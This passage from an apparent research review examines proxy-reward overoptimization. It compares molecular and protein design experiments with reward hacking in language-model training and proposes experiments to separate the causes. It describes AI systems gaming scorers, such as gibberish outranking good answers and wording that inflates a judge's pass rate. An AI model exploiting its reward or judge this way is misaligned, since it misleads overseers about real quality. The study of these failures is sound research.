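Chemists and biologists often have measurements for hundreds or thousands of molecules and want to find one that is better than any of them. They commonly train a model to predict the measured property, then search for new designs with high predicted values. The prediction is the proxy reward, and the true reward is what a laboratory would measure. A model can be accurate on molecules like those it was trained on but badly wrong on those the search finds. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* counts this among the field's main difficulties and calls it reward hacking, as language-model researchers do.

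Researchers in this field often run several very different searches against one predictor. They sometimes also make and test the resulting designs, so a physical experiment takes the place of a gold reward model.

### Three searches tested in living cells

Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, designed short stretches of DNA that switch on a gene in one type of human cell but not in two others. Their predictor was a neural network called Malinois, trained on measurements of 776,474 sequences, each 200 letters long. On chromosomes held out from training, its predictions correlated with measured activity at 0.88 to 0.89. The proxy reward was the predicted activity in the target cells minus the higher of the two predictions for the other cells.

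Three algorithms searched for sequences with a high proxy reward: an evolutionary algorithm, simulated annealing (which makes random changes and accepts fewer of those that lower the reward as the search goes on), and gradient search. DNA letters cannot change gradually, so the gradient method adjusts the probability of each letter at each position. Each algorithm produced 4,000 designs per cell type. Gosai and colleagues also scanned the human genome for the natural sequences with the best predictions, and picked a second natural group using standard biochemical signs of gene regulation. They then measured every sequence in all three cell types.

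| Source of the sequences | Share specific to the target cells | Share passing a fourfold stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by the three algorithms | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| Designed with a penalty on the predictor's favourite patterns | 92.4% | 30.8% |
| Natural, chosen by the predictor | 73.6% | 21.5% |
| Natural, chosen by biochemical signs | 40.6% | 4.7% |

The genome scan resembles best-of-n sampling in which evolution generated the candidates. The algorithms instead produced sequences unlike any in the genome. These sequences had higher predicted scores and higher measured specificity, so there was no overoptimization at this level of optimization.

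Gradient search did slightly better than the other two methods. On average, its designs separated the target cells from the others by a factor about 1.3 times that of simulated annealing and 1.5 times that of the evolutionary algorithm. In Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's simulation, by contrast, gradient search did worse than sampling when the proxy was trained on values. But the averages for the cell designs do not compare designs with equal predicted scores, so gradient search may have done better there only because it reached higher predictions.

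The penalized designs test for one kind of exploitation. Malinois strongly favoured certain short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind, and overuse of a pattern can be a sign that a search has found a scoring error. If that had been the case here, discouraging the patterns should have done little harm. Instead, the share of designs passing the stricter test fell from 54.7% to 30.8%, so the patterns were probably doing real work. (The penalized designs all came from gradient search, the others from all three algorithms.)

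The predictor was trained on an unusually large dataset from the same kind of experiment that later tested the designs. Its predictions for the tested library still had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the measurements. After the cell-culture tests, Gosai and colleagues tested six selected designs in zebrafish, and four worked as intended.

Success with gradient search on DNA is weak evidence that the method would be safe on text, where the reward model's task is harder. Any string of 200 DNA letters is a legitimate candidate that a cell can process, but most strings of tokens are gibberish. Zhang and colleagues' search found gibberish that a reward model scored above good answers.

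### Proteins far from the training data

Proteins tolerate mutations less well than regulatory DNA does, because a protein usually has to fold into a stable shape to function. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tested how far a search can move before predictions fail. They used GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies, and trained their predictors only on variants with one or two mutations.

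Fahlberg and colleagues used the same search method, simulated annealing, with eight predictors: a linear model, a simple fully connected network, three convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed, a graph network that used the protein's structure, and two ensembles of 100 convolutional networks. For each predictor, they selected 41 designs at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 mutations away from natural GB1.

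With 5 or 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the linear and fully connected models bound more strongly than natural GB1. Success fell sharply with more mutations. The most heavily mutated design that worked had 20 mutations and bound much more weakly than natural GB1. Each predictor stayed the same throughout, so its reliability depended on how many mutations the designs had.

The random seed also mattered more farther from the natural protein. One hundred networks with the same architecture and training data agreed closely on proteins within two mutations of it. Beyond that their predictions diverged, and some became too extreme to be plausible. Few of the ten-mutation designs from single convolutional networks bound strongly. Designs from the ensembles, which used the median or a low percentile of the 100 predictions, did as well as those from the simple models. Much of the single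 networks' error was therefore specific to one seed, and combining the predictions removed it.

Other errors were common to a whole type of network. Convolutional and graph networks produced proteins with up to 50 mutations that apparently still folded but no longer bound antibodies. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned general rules of folding and given less weight to the binding surface. The graph network had been the best at identifying strong four-mutation variants in existing data, yet it did worse than the simple models at design. Raychev and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between their judges' accuracy on fixed stories and the quality of the policies trained with those judges.

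### Two protein studies from 2026

Newer protein generators have also been tested in the laboratory, but usually the scorers differed too. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to design proteins that help immune cells recognize CD20, a molecule on the surface of lymphoma cells. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (5.9%) caused a significant response, and individual teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

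That range is much wider than the differences between Gosai and colleagues' three algorithms, but it can't be attributed to the generators. Eighteen teams used the same generator, RFdiffusion, and teams differed in how they refined its output, which scores they used for selection and which structure of CD20 they targeted.

*ProteoCraft* (2026) describes a search that uses gradients only to propose where to change a protein. These gradients are approximate and come from a structure predictor. A full run of a folding model, without gradients, then scores the changed sequence. The search kept its advantage under two scoring methods that were independent of it. In the laboratory, 82.9% of the small proteins it designed for PD-L1, an immune-system target, bound to that target. Gradient-guided proposals can therefore lead to working proteins, but the hit rate alone isn't enough to determine how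 much the separate scoring step contributed.

### Optimization scores and control scores

Scoring the designs with a second predictor is a cheaper check than a laboratory test. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz and colleagues, 2019) used this check, and *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeated and reinterpreted the experiment.

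The task was to design molecules that act on one of three proteins important in drug research. The datasets were small, with 842 molecules for EGFR (40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active). Renz and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained three random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A forest's score for a molecule is the share of its trees that classify the molecule as active.

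- The optimization score came from a forest trained on the first half, and the search tried to maximize it.
- The model control score came from a forest trained on the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control score came from a forest trained on the second half.

Three generators searched for molecules with high optimization scores, without following the scorer's gradient. A genetic algorithm mutated and recombined molecules. A neural network wrote molecules as text and retrained on its own highest-scoring output. The third method moved a swarm of points through a latent space, a numerical encoding in which nearby points represent similar molecules.

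As the optimization score rose, the control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one particular model or its training data. They recommended stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

### Search or predictor?

Langevin and colleagues objected that the scores might disagree just as much on molecules that didn't come from a search. Regressional Goodhart makes some disagreement inevitable, even without exploitation. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5, molecules that are 3 standard deviations above the mean on one will average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the other.

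To check, they set aside 10% of each dataset before training the forests, and added chemically similar variants to this sample. Among the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the optimization and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average in all three datasets. For EGFR, the top molecules had optimization scores of 0.5 to 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

This is unsurprising because there are few active molecules. Each half of the EGFR data contains about 20. A forest trained on one half may identify molecules similar to its own 20 as active but miss those similar to the other 20. A low control score can then result from gaps in the control model's training data rather than a defect in the molecule.

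Langevin and colleagues next asked what control scores to expect for the generated molecules, given their optimization scores. This is Garrabrant's comparison at matched proxy reward, with a control score in place of the true reward. The observed control scores never fell below the expected range, so the original disagreement between the predictors could explain the whole divergence.

However, the test could easily miss exploitation. The expected range was meant to contain 95% of individual molecules, but Langevin and colleagues compared it with averages over many molecules. If the expected control scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the range runs from about 0 to 0.4, so generated molecules could average 0.05, a quarter of the expected value, without failing the test. The comparison also provides no information about generated molecules that scored higher than any in the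 held-out sample.

A second experiment used predictors that agreed from the start. For a new target, ALDH1, Langevin and colleagues paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they changed the forests' settings so that the forests were less sensitive to individual training examples. The same three generators then produced no major gap between the optimization and control scores.

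This supports Langevin and colleagues' view that the predictors matter, but they also changed the source of candidates. Renz and colleagues had started the searches from a random sample of a large public database. Langevin and colleagues started them from held-out molecules of the same kind as the predictors' training data, because any other starting point would create a mismatch with that data. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better predictors and how much from a better starting population.

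Even when predictors agreed, the chemistry was not always sensible. In both tasks, the text-writing network produced molecules unlike any drug, with features such as repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur-sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the searches may still exploit biases. Nobody made the molecules, so the dispute concerns only how far the predictors agree.

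### Splitting the gap in two

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, examined the dispute with a simulated ground truth. They divide the average gap between predicted and true quality into two parts. Let f be the predictor trained on N molecules, f∞ the predictor one would get from unlimited data of the same kind, and f* the truth. Averaged over the generator's molecules,

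f − f* = (f − f∞) + (f∞ − f*).

The first part comes from having limited data. The second remains even with unlimited data, because the model is too simple to be right everywhere and was fitted to the training molecules rather than the ones the generator produces. This second part tends to grow as the generator moves away from the training data.

In their experiment, a reinforcement learning policy built molecules from purchasable ingredients using known reactions. With 128 training molecules, the second part of the gap was about twice the first. More data shrank the first part, while the policy's molecules and their true quality hardly changed. A gap can therefore widen or narrow because of the predictor's data alone, as Langevin and colleagues had argued. The molecules' true quality was also well above that of molecules from a random policy (6.8 against 5.8 on a logarithmic potency scale),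 so the proxy overstated a real improvement.

The second part depended on the generator. When Kajino and colleagues trained the policy to imitate how known molecules could have been built, this part tended to shrink, but the true quality of the designs tended to fall too.

They also show why control scores from a split dataset are unreliable. The estimated gap is supposed to measure the bias from limited data, but its error shrinks like 1/N, the same rate as the bias, so more data does not make the two easier to tell apart. Repeatedly resampling the full dataset and retraining gives an error that shrinks like 1/N².

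Together, the experiments support Langevin and colleagues' narrow claim that a gap between optimization and control scores is not enough to show that the search is at fault. They don't support the broader claim that the predictors explain the whole gap. In the one experiment where the ground truth was known, most of the gap at 128 molecules was of the kind that depends on which molecules the generator produces.

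### Keeping the search close to known designs

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, built the source of candidates into the objective. Their method, CbAS, first trains a generative model on known sequences. This model is the prior, p(x), and it gives each sequence x a probability. The goal is then to sample from

p(x | success) ∝ P(success | x) · p(x),

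where P(success | x) is the predictor's estimate that x meets the design target. Suppose one sequence has an estimated 90% chance of success and a prior probability of one in a million, while another has a 30% chance and a prior probability of one in a thousand. A search that looks only at the predictor prefers the first. CbAS gives the second 333 times as much weight.

Very few samples from the prior will meet an ambitious target, so CbAS approaches it in stages:

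1. Draw sequences from the current search model, which starts as a copy of the prior.
2. Set a provisional target based on the best predictions so far, and never lower it.
3. Weight each sequence by its estimated chance of meeting that target, times its probability under the prior divided by its probability under the search model.
4. Refit the search model to the weighted sequences and repeat.

A related method, DbAS, leaves out the probability ratio in step 3. Comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the prior.

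Brookes and colleagues ran CbAS and seven other methods on the same predictors to design brighter fluorescent proteins. A statistical model fitted to real measurements served as the ground truth. They trained the predictors and the prior on 5,000 sequences drawn from the dimmest fifth of the data, so any good design required extrapolation. Each method could use up to 10,000 samples or gradient steps, and they repeated the comparison with a single neural network, an ensemble of 5 and an ensemble of 20.

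They also compared the true brightness of sequences at several percentiles of predicted brightness, which directly examines the function m(u) from the theory of best-of-n. With CbAS, true brightness rose with predicted brightness throughout the range, and its best designs were the brightest overall. DbAS and the two other methods without any prior moved into regions where the predictions were unreliable.

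This agrees with the image experiments, in which search confined to realistic drawings found far fewer errors. But the setting favoured a prior, because the predictors had seen only dim proteins and were bound to predict bright ones poorly. By contrast, Gosai and colleagues' predictor was accurate well beyond natural sequences, and restricting the search to sequences from the genome would have excluded most of their best designs.

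### Ranking design methods without a laboratory

Many papers on sequence design compare methods only by the score that a trained predictor, or "oracle", gives to their output. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) checked whether such comparisons are reliable. They ran 12 methods, took 128 sequences from each, and ranked the methods by their highest-scoring sequence.

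When one oracle for fluorescent proteins was retrained with five random seeds, the top-ranked method changed with the seed, and three different methods ranked first at least once. Changing the oracle's architecture affected the rankings more. The methods that ranked first and second under one oracle ranked tenth and last under another. Surana and colleagues attribute much of this to oracles failing on sequences unlike their training data.

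Some comparisons were stable, though. On the fluorescent protein, CbAS ranked above all three versions of gradient ascent under every oracle. On a second task, with 50-letter DNA sequences, it ranked below all three under every seed. The better kind of search may therefore depend on the task, though only measurements could confirm either ranking.

Comparing methods by the number of designs they evaluate can also mislead, because a generator that needs fewer evaluations to reach high scores can seem to exploit the score sooner. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) compares several generators on a docking score, which estimates by simulation how well a molecule fits a protein. Saturn, a generator trained on a large database of known molecules, needed 10,000 evaluations to match the best scores that four other methods reached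 with 400,000. Its top molecules were heavy and greasy, which is a known way to get a good docking score without being a good drug. A plot against the number of evaluations would make Saturn seem to exploit the score 40 times sooner, even if all five methods produced equally greasy molecules at the same docking score.

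## What the scaling curves confound and how to separate it

The language-model curves use KL divergence instead of counting evaluations, but KL also has problems. The shape of a curve also depends on which answers trained the scorer, how the search produced candidates and how the researchers scaled the rewards. Any of these could create an apparent difference between generators or hide a real one.

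### KL counts changes that don't matter

Suppose a model chooses between "big" and "large" at random in 20 places in an answer. Training it to always write "big" increases its KL divergence from the original model by 20·log 2, or 13.9 nats, without changing the answer's quality. Suppose it also answers a yes-or-no question at random. Training it to always give the wrong answer adds only 0.69 nats but lowers its accuracy on that question from 50% to zero.

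Gao and colleagues warn about KL for both reasons, and OpenAI wrote in its post on best-of-n that "not all nats are equal". On a KL plot, a method that changes a lot of irrelevant wording will seem slow to overoptimize.

One remedy is to split the KL divergence into two parts:

KL of the answers = KL of their proxy scores + average KL among answers with the same score.

Best-of-n selects on score alone, so its second part is zero when no scores tie. In the "big" and "large" example, the first part is zero if the scorer gives the same score whichever word is used. Plotting true reward against the first part would therefore compare reinforcement learning and best-of-n more fairly. The second part also matters, because the average true reward at a given score can change only if the mix of answers at that score changes. The 2022 curves show only the total. Estimating the two parts requires some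 answers from the base policy that score as high as the optimized policy's, so it is impractical for policies that have moved very far from the base policy.

The size of an edit is also a poor measure of optimization. Wahi describes a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

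### Distance from the scorer's training data

In both the 2022 experiments and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the base policy wrote the answers used to train the proxy. Moving away from the base policy therefore meant moving away from the proxy's training data. If true reward falls at 10 nats, either distance could be the cause.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that the distance between the policy's answers and the reward model's training data can cause overoptimization even with unlimited labels. A reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly will fit them best where it has data, and the best fit changes as the policy's answers change.

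For example, suppose the true reward is x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 5, and the scorer can only learn a straight line. If its training answers are normally distributed around x = 0, the best line has a slope of 1, so the score rises with x. If they are centred on x = 7, the slope is −0.4 and the score falls with x. A policy at x = 7 is equally far from its base in both cases, but only the scorer trained on answers around x = 7 would push it back towards the peak.

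Ackermann and colleagues correct for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the current policy without collecting new labels. They pause reinforcement learning at intervals and retrain the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. To get a pair's weight, they divide each answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the base policy, then multiply the two ratios. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than standard PPO or DPO. The labels and the base policy stayed the same, so the improvement suggests that the mismatch matters.

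The correction becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the base policy. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical pair of answers from the current policy is about 485 million (e^20) times more likely under that policy than under the base policy. A dataset of 100,000 pairs from the base policy would probably contain nothing similar. Flattening the weights stabilizes the estimate but only partly corrects the mismatch.

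Collecting new answers avoids this limit. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores in their runs that restarted from the base policy each round. The mismatch grew once the policy's answers no longer resembled those in the proxy's data. It grew fastest in the first round, when the base policy had written all the data. Later proxies in this comparison also had more data, which may explain part of the difference.

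Razin and colleagues trained scorers on different mixtures of answers. Scorers that were accurate on the public answers but less accurate on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. The experiment used the same initial policy throughout, so it does not show whether a different policy would have reversed the scorers' ranking.

### A generator that changes during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model that generates the candidate answers at every step. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can stall learning even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

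Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal answer, averaged over prompts. If the policy gives an optimal answer 20% of the time, that number is 5, and best-of-20 with an accurate scorer fails to find one only 1.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make optimal answers much rarer than they were at the start, which they call coverage collapse.

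Suppose a policy gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.2 and a decent answer, worth 0.9, with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.2 is spread thinly over thousands of worthless answers, so the average reward is 0.74. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the scores that determine these probabilities. Each answer's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. This product is 0.2 · 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 · 0.16 = 0.096 for the decent one. A small step raises the average reward but makes the best answer less likely.

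Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this continues until the best answer is extremely rare. The base policy needs at most 6 draws on average to produce an optimal answer, but the number of training steps needed to stay within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. The reward rises throughout the collapse and then stays nearly flat for a long time.

A KL penalty towards the base policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve also allows the collapse. Repeatedly updating the penalty's reference to the most recent policy does preserve coverage under the paper's assumptions.

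The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It predicts that true reward will plateau rather than decline, and a researcher could mistake this plateau for the effect of errors in the proxy. To check, the researcher could train the same policy directly on the gold reward with the same settings. If the plateau remains, proxy errors cannot be the cause. Running best-of-n from saved checkpoints would show whether good answers had become harder for the policy to produce.

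In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's indirect limit on how far each update moves from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial policy. They did not know why. Better coverage is one possible reason under the theory, but they did not measure it.

The order in which a method sees its samples can also matter. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares online methods, which learn from fresh samples of the current policy, with offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. In one experiment, an offline method trained on all the samples from an online run, in shuffled order. The offline method still performed worse than the online one in a comparison of performance against KL. A list of the answers a method trained on therefore doesn't fully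 describe its source of candidates.

### The limited reach of best-of-n

Best-of-n experiments cover only the low end of the KL range that reinforcement learning can reach. The 2022 study stopped at about 10 nats and the 2026 study at 8.0. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt, and reaching 200, which Wolf and colleagues exceeded, would take about 2 × 10^87.

A generator can look safe because its peak lies outside the range of the experiment. An error that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing among 1,000 draws, but an error that affects one in a million has only a 6% chance of appearing among 60,000. Comparing the gap at scores that all the generators can reach is more reliable than comparing where their curves peak. Researchers could also plant a scoring error and adjust the prompts or decoding so that each generator triggers it at a known rate.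 That would separate how often a generator triggers an error from how much damage the error does.

### Errors that the proxy and gold models share

A gold reward model can share the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings. All their reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, including any mistaken ones.

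Suppose true quality has variance 1, the gold score adds an error with variance 0.6, and the proxy adds a further error with variance 0.4 to the gold score, with all three independent and normally distributed. Each extra unit of proxy reward then raises the gold score by 0.8 on average but true quality by only 0.5. The experiment would understate the gap between proxy reward and true quality, and would do so more for a generator whose answers often trigger the error that the gold score and proxy share. This could hide a difference between generators or make the worse one look better.

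In the 2026 study, the gold model came from the Llama family and the proxies from Qwen3. Using different families reduces errors that come from a common architecture, but not errors that the proxies learn from the gold labels. Removing the learned errors requires a different kind of measurement, such as checking final answers, making the molecules or asking people.

### Where zero is and how large a unit is

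Gao and colleagues centred each reward model's scores on the initial policy's average. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures gains from each prompt's average at n = 1. It expresses gold gains in a fixed unit but divides each proxy's scores by that proxy's own standard deviation. Its gold and proxy curves are therefore in different units, so the distance between them does not measure the difference between gold and proxy gains.

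These choices are reasonable for a single generator but can hide differences between generators. Suppose a scorer overrates every answer from one model by two points. Centring the scores on that model's average removes the bias from the plot, but the bias would still distort selection from a pool of several models' answers.

Dividing by each generator's own standard deviation also hides differences in how much true reward improves. Suppose two generators have the same correlation of 0.7 between proxy and true reward, but the standard deviation of true reward is 2 for one and 0.5 for the other. Best-of-100 then gains 3.5 units with the first and 0.88 with the second, but the curves coincide after the division.

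The solution is to set the zero and unit of the reward scale from one shared set of reference answers and publish each generator's original average and spread. Wahi also suggests reporting both rewards and how much the gap between them has changed since the base policy. This separates the bias that existed before optimization from the bias that optimization added.

### Two policies from one family

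The 2022 comparison of policy sizes covered only two GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that trends might appear with more sizes. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless later cited the result as part of their reason for using a single policy.

The 2022 paper also reports that the larger policy moved less in KL over the same number of reinforcement learning steps. This is evidence against the idea that the 2022 result differs from that of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment because larger policies move further per step. That explanation could still hold for the stories, since the training methods differed.

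A better test would include several model families and match some models on initial accuracy, which would make it easier to separate the effects of size, writing style and room for improvement.

### Four ways to match generators

Researchers can compare generators at equal n, equal KL, equal proxy reward or equal proxy quantile. These comparisons can give different answers even without measurement error.

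Suppose a varied generator's answers have proxy rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 50, and each answer's true reward is 60% of its proxy reward. A repetitive generator gives only two answers. It has a 90% chance of giving a worthless answer, whose proxy and true rewards are both 0, and a 10% chance of giving a good answer, whose proxy reward is 100 and true reward is 50.

| What the comparison holds equal | True reward, varied generator | True reward, repetitive generator | Better generator |
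|---|---|---|---|
| 4 draws | 24.0 | 17.2 | Varied |
| KL of 0.64 nats | 24.0 | At least 26.1 | Repetitive |
| Average proxy reward of 40 | 24.0 | 20.0 | Varied |
| 95th percentile of its own scores | 28.5 | 50.0 | Repetitive |

Comparing the generators at equal n and at equal KL gives different results because of ties. The varied generator reaches a KL of 0.64 nats with 4 draws. The repetitive one reaches only 0.56 nats with 7 draws, when its average true reward is 26.1. The quantile comparison also depends on the chosen quantile. At the 80th percentile, the varied generator has a true reward of 24 and the repetitive one has 0.

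Matching on n is useful to someone with a fixed sampling budget. Matching on quantiles removes constant shifts in the scores, much as re-tuning a threshold does. Matching on KL is mainly useful for comparing settings of one method on one generator.

The best way to test whether the scorer is less accurate on one generator's answers is to compare individual answers with equal proxy rewards, as in the small-network simulation. Matching average proxy rewards, as in the table, is a weaker control. Matching individual answers would be almost useless here, though, because the two generators' scores overlap only at 0. For comparisons that include gradient search, proxy reward is the most practical basis, because gradient search has no obvious equivalent of n and its KL divergence can be infinite.

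### A crossed experiment

Separating the explanations requires training several scorers, each on samples from a different generator, and testing every scorer on every generator. All the scorers would have the same architecture, prompts and number of labels. The true reward would come from an outside check. Training each scorer several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

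The table gives invented proxy-true gaps for two generators, A and B, at equal individual proxy rewards.

| Explanation | Source of the scorer's training answers | Gap on A's answers | Gap on B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only optimization strength matters | A | 4 | 4 |
| Only optimization strength matters | B | 4 | 4 |
| The scorer fails on unfamiliar answers | A | 2 | 6 |
| The scorer fails on unfamiliar answers | B | 6 | 2 |
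| B's answers are harder to score | A | 2 | 6 |
| B's answers are harder to score | B | 2 | 6 |

With one scorer trained on A's answers, the gaps would be 2 and 6 under either of the last two explanations. If each generator had its own scorer and unfamiliar answers were the problem, the gaps would be 2 and 2, and the experimenters might conclude that the generator doesn't matter. This could affect Gao and colleagues' 2022 comparison of policy sizes, because they say that the training pairs came from "the policy", which leaves it unclear whether each size had its own proxy.

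The same experiment should also run best-of-n and gradient search against every scorer. Gradient search would start from each generator's samples, and the experiment would record the candidates along the way, including those with scores that best-of-n can also reach. Candidates with equal scores should have the same average true reward under both methods if only the strength of the search matters, and different averages if the source matters. The linear model predicts that gradient search will do worse where the generator's samples vary little in the direction of the scorer's errors.

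An experiment could vary dimension by changing the length of the answers or the size of the latent space. Longer answers may be harder to score, so they may need more labels to keep the scorers' error on new samples the same at every length. If dimension has no effect of its own, the gap at equal proxy reward should then stay constant. If the gap grew only under gradient search, that would suggest that the extra dimensions had added scoring errors that the generator seldom reaches. Measuring the effective dimension of the samples would also help, since longer texts don't necessarily vary in more ways.

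### Parts of the experiment that exist

Several studies have covered parts of this design.

| Study | Generators | Scorers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Two sizes of GPT-3 policy | Proxies of two sizes | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning |
| Razin and colleagues, first experiment | One policy | Five, trained on different mixtures of answers | Reinforcement learning |
| Razin and colleagues, second experiment | Several Pythia and Llama policies | Four public reward models | Reinforcement learning |
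| Zhou and colleagues | 15 language models | The same 15 models as verifiers | Filtering of sampled answers |
| Malik and colleagues | One policy, Tulu 3 8B | 113 for best-of-16, 17 for reinforcement learning | Both |

Zhou and colleagues compared the most combinations of generator and scorer, but they did not train the verifiers on particular generators' answers. Razin and colleagues varied the scorer's data and the policy separately. Varying both together would come close to the crossed design for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' experiments also show how KL can be misleading when scorers differ, since policies trained with more accurate scorers usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL.

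Malik and colleagues found that the search method affected which reward models performed well. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87. With PPO, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, provided they shared the policy's lineage and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Otherwise, results dropped sharply.

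The difference between PPO and best-of-16 could come from PPO changing the generator or from PPO optimizing more strongly, because best-of-16 reaches only 1.8 nats of KL divergence. Repeating PPO with a weaker KL penalty did not remove the drop, but Malik and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal proxy reward. None of the studies in the table used gradient search on individual answers or varied dimension while holding the scorer's accuracy constant.
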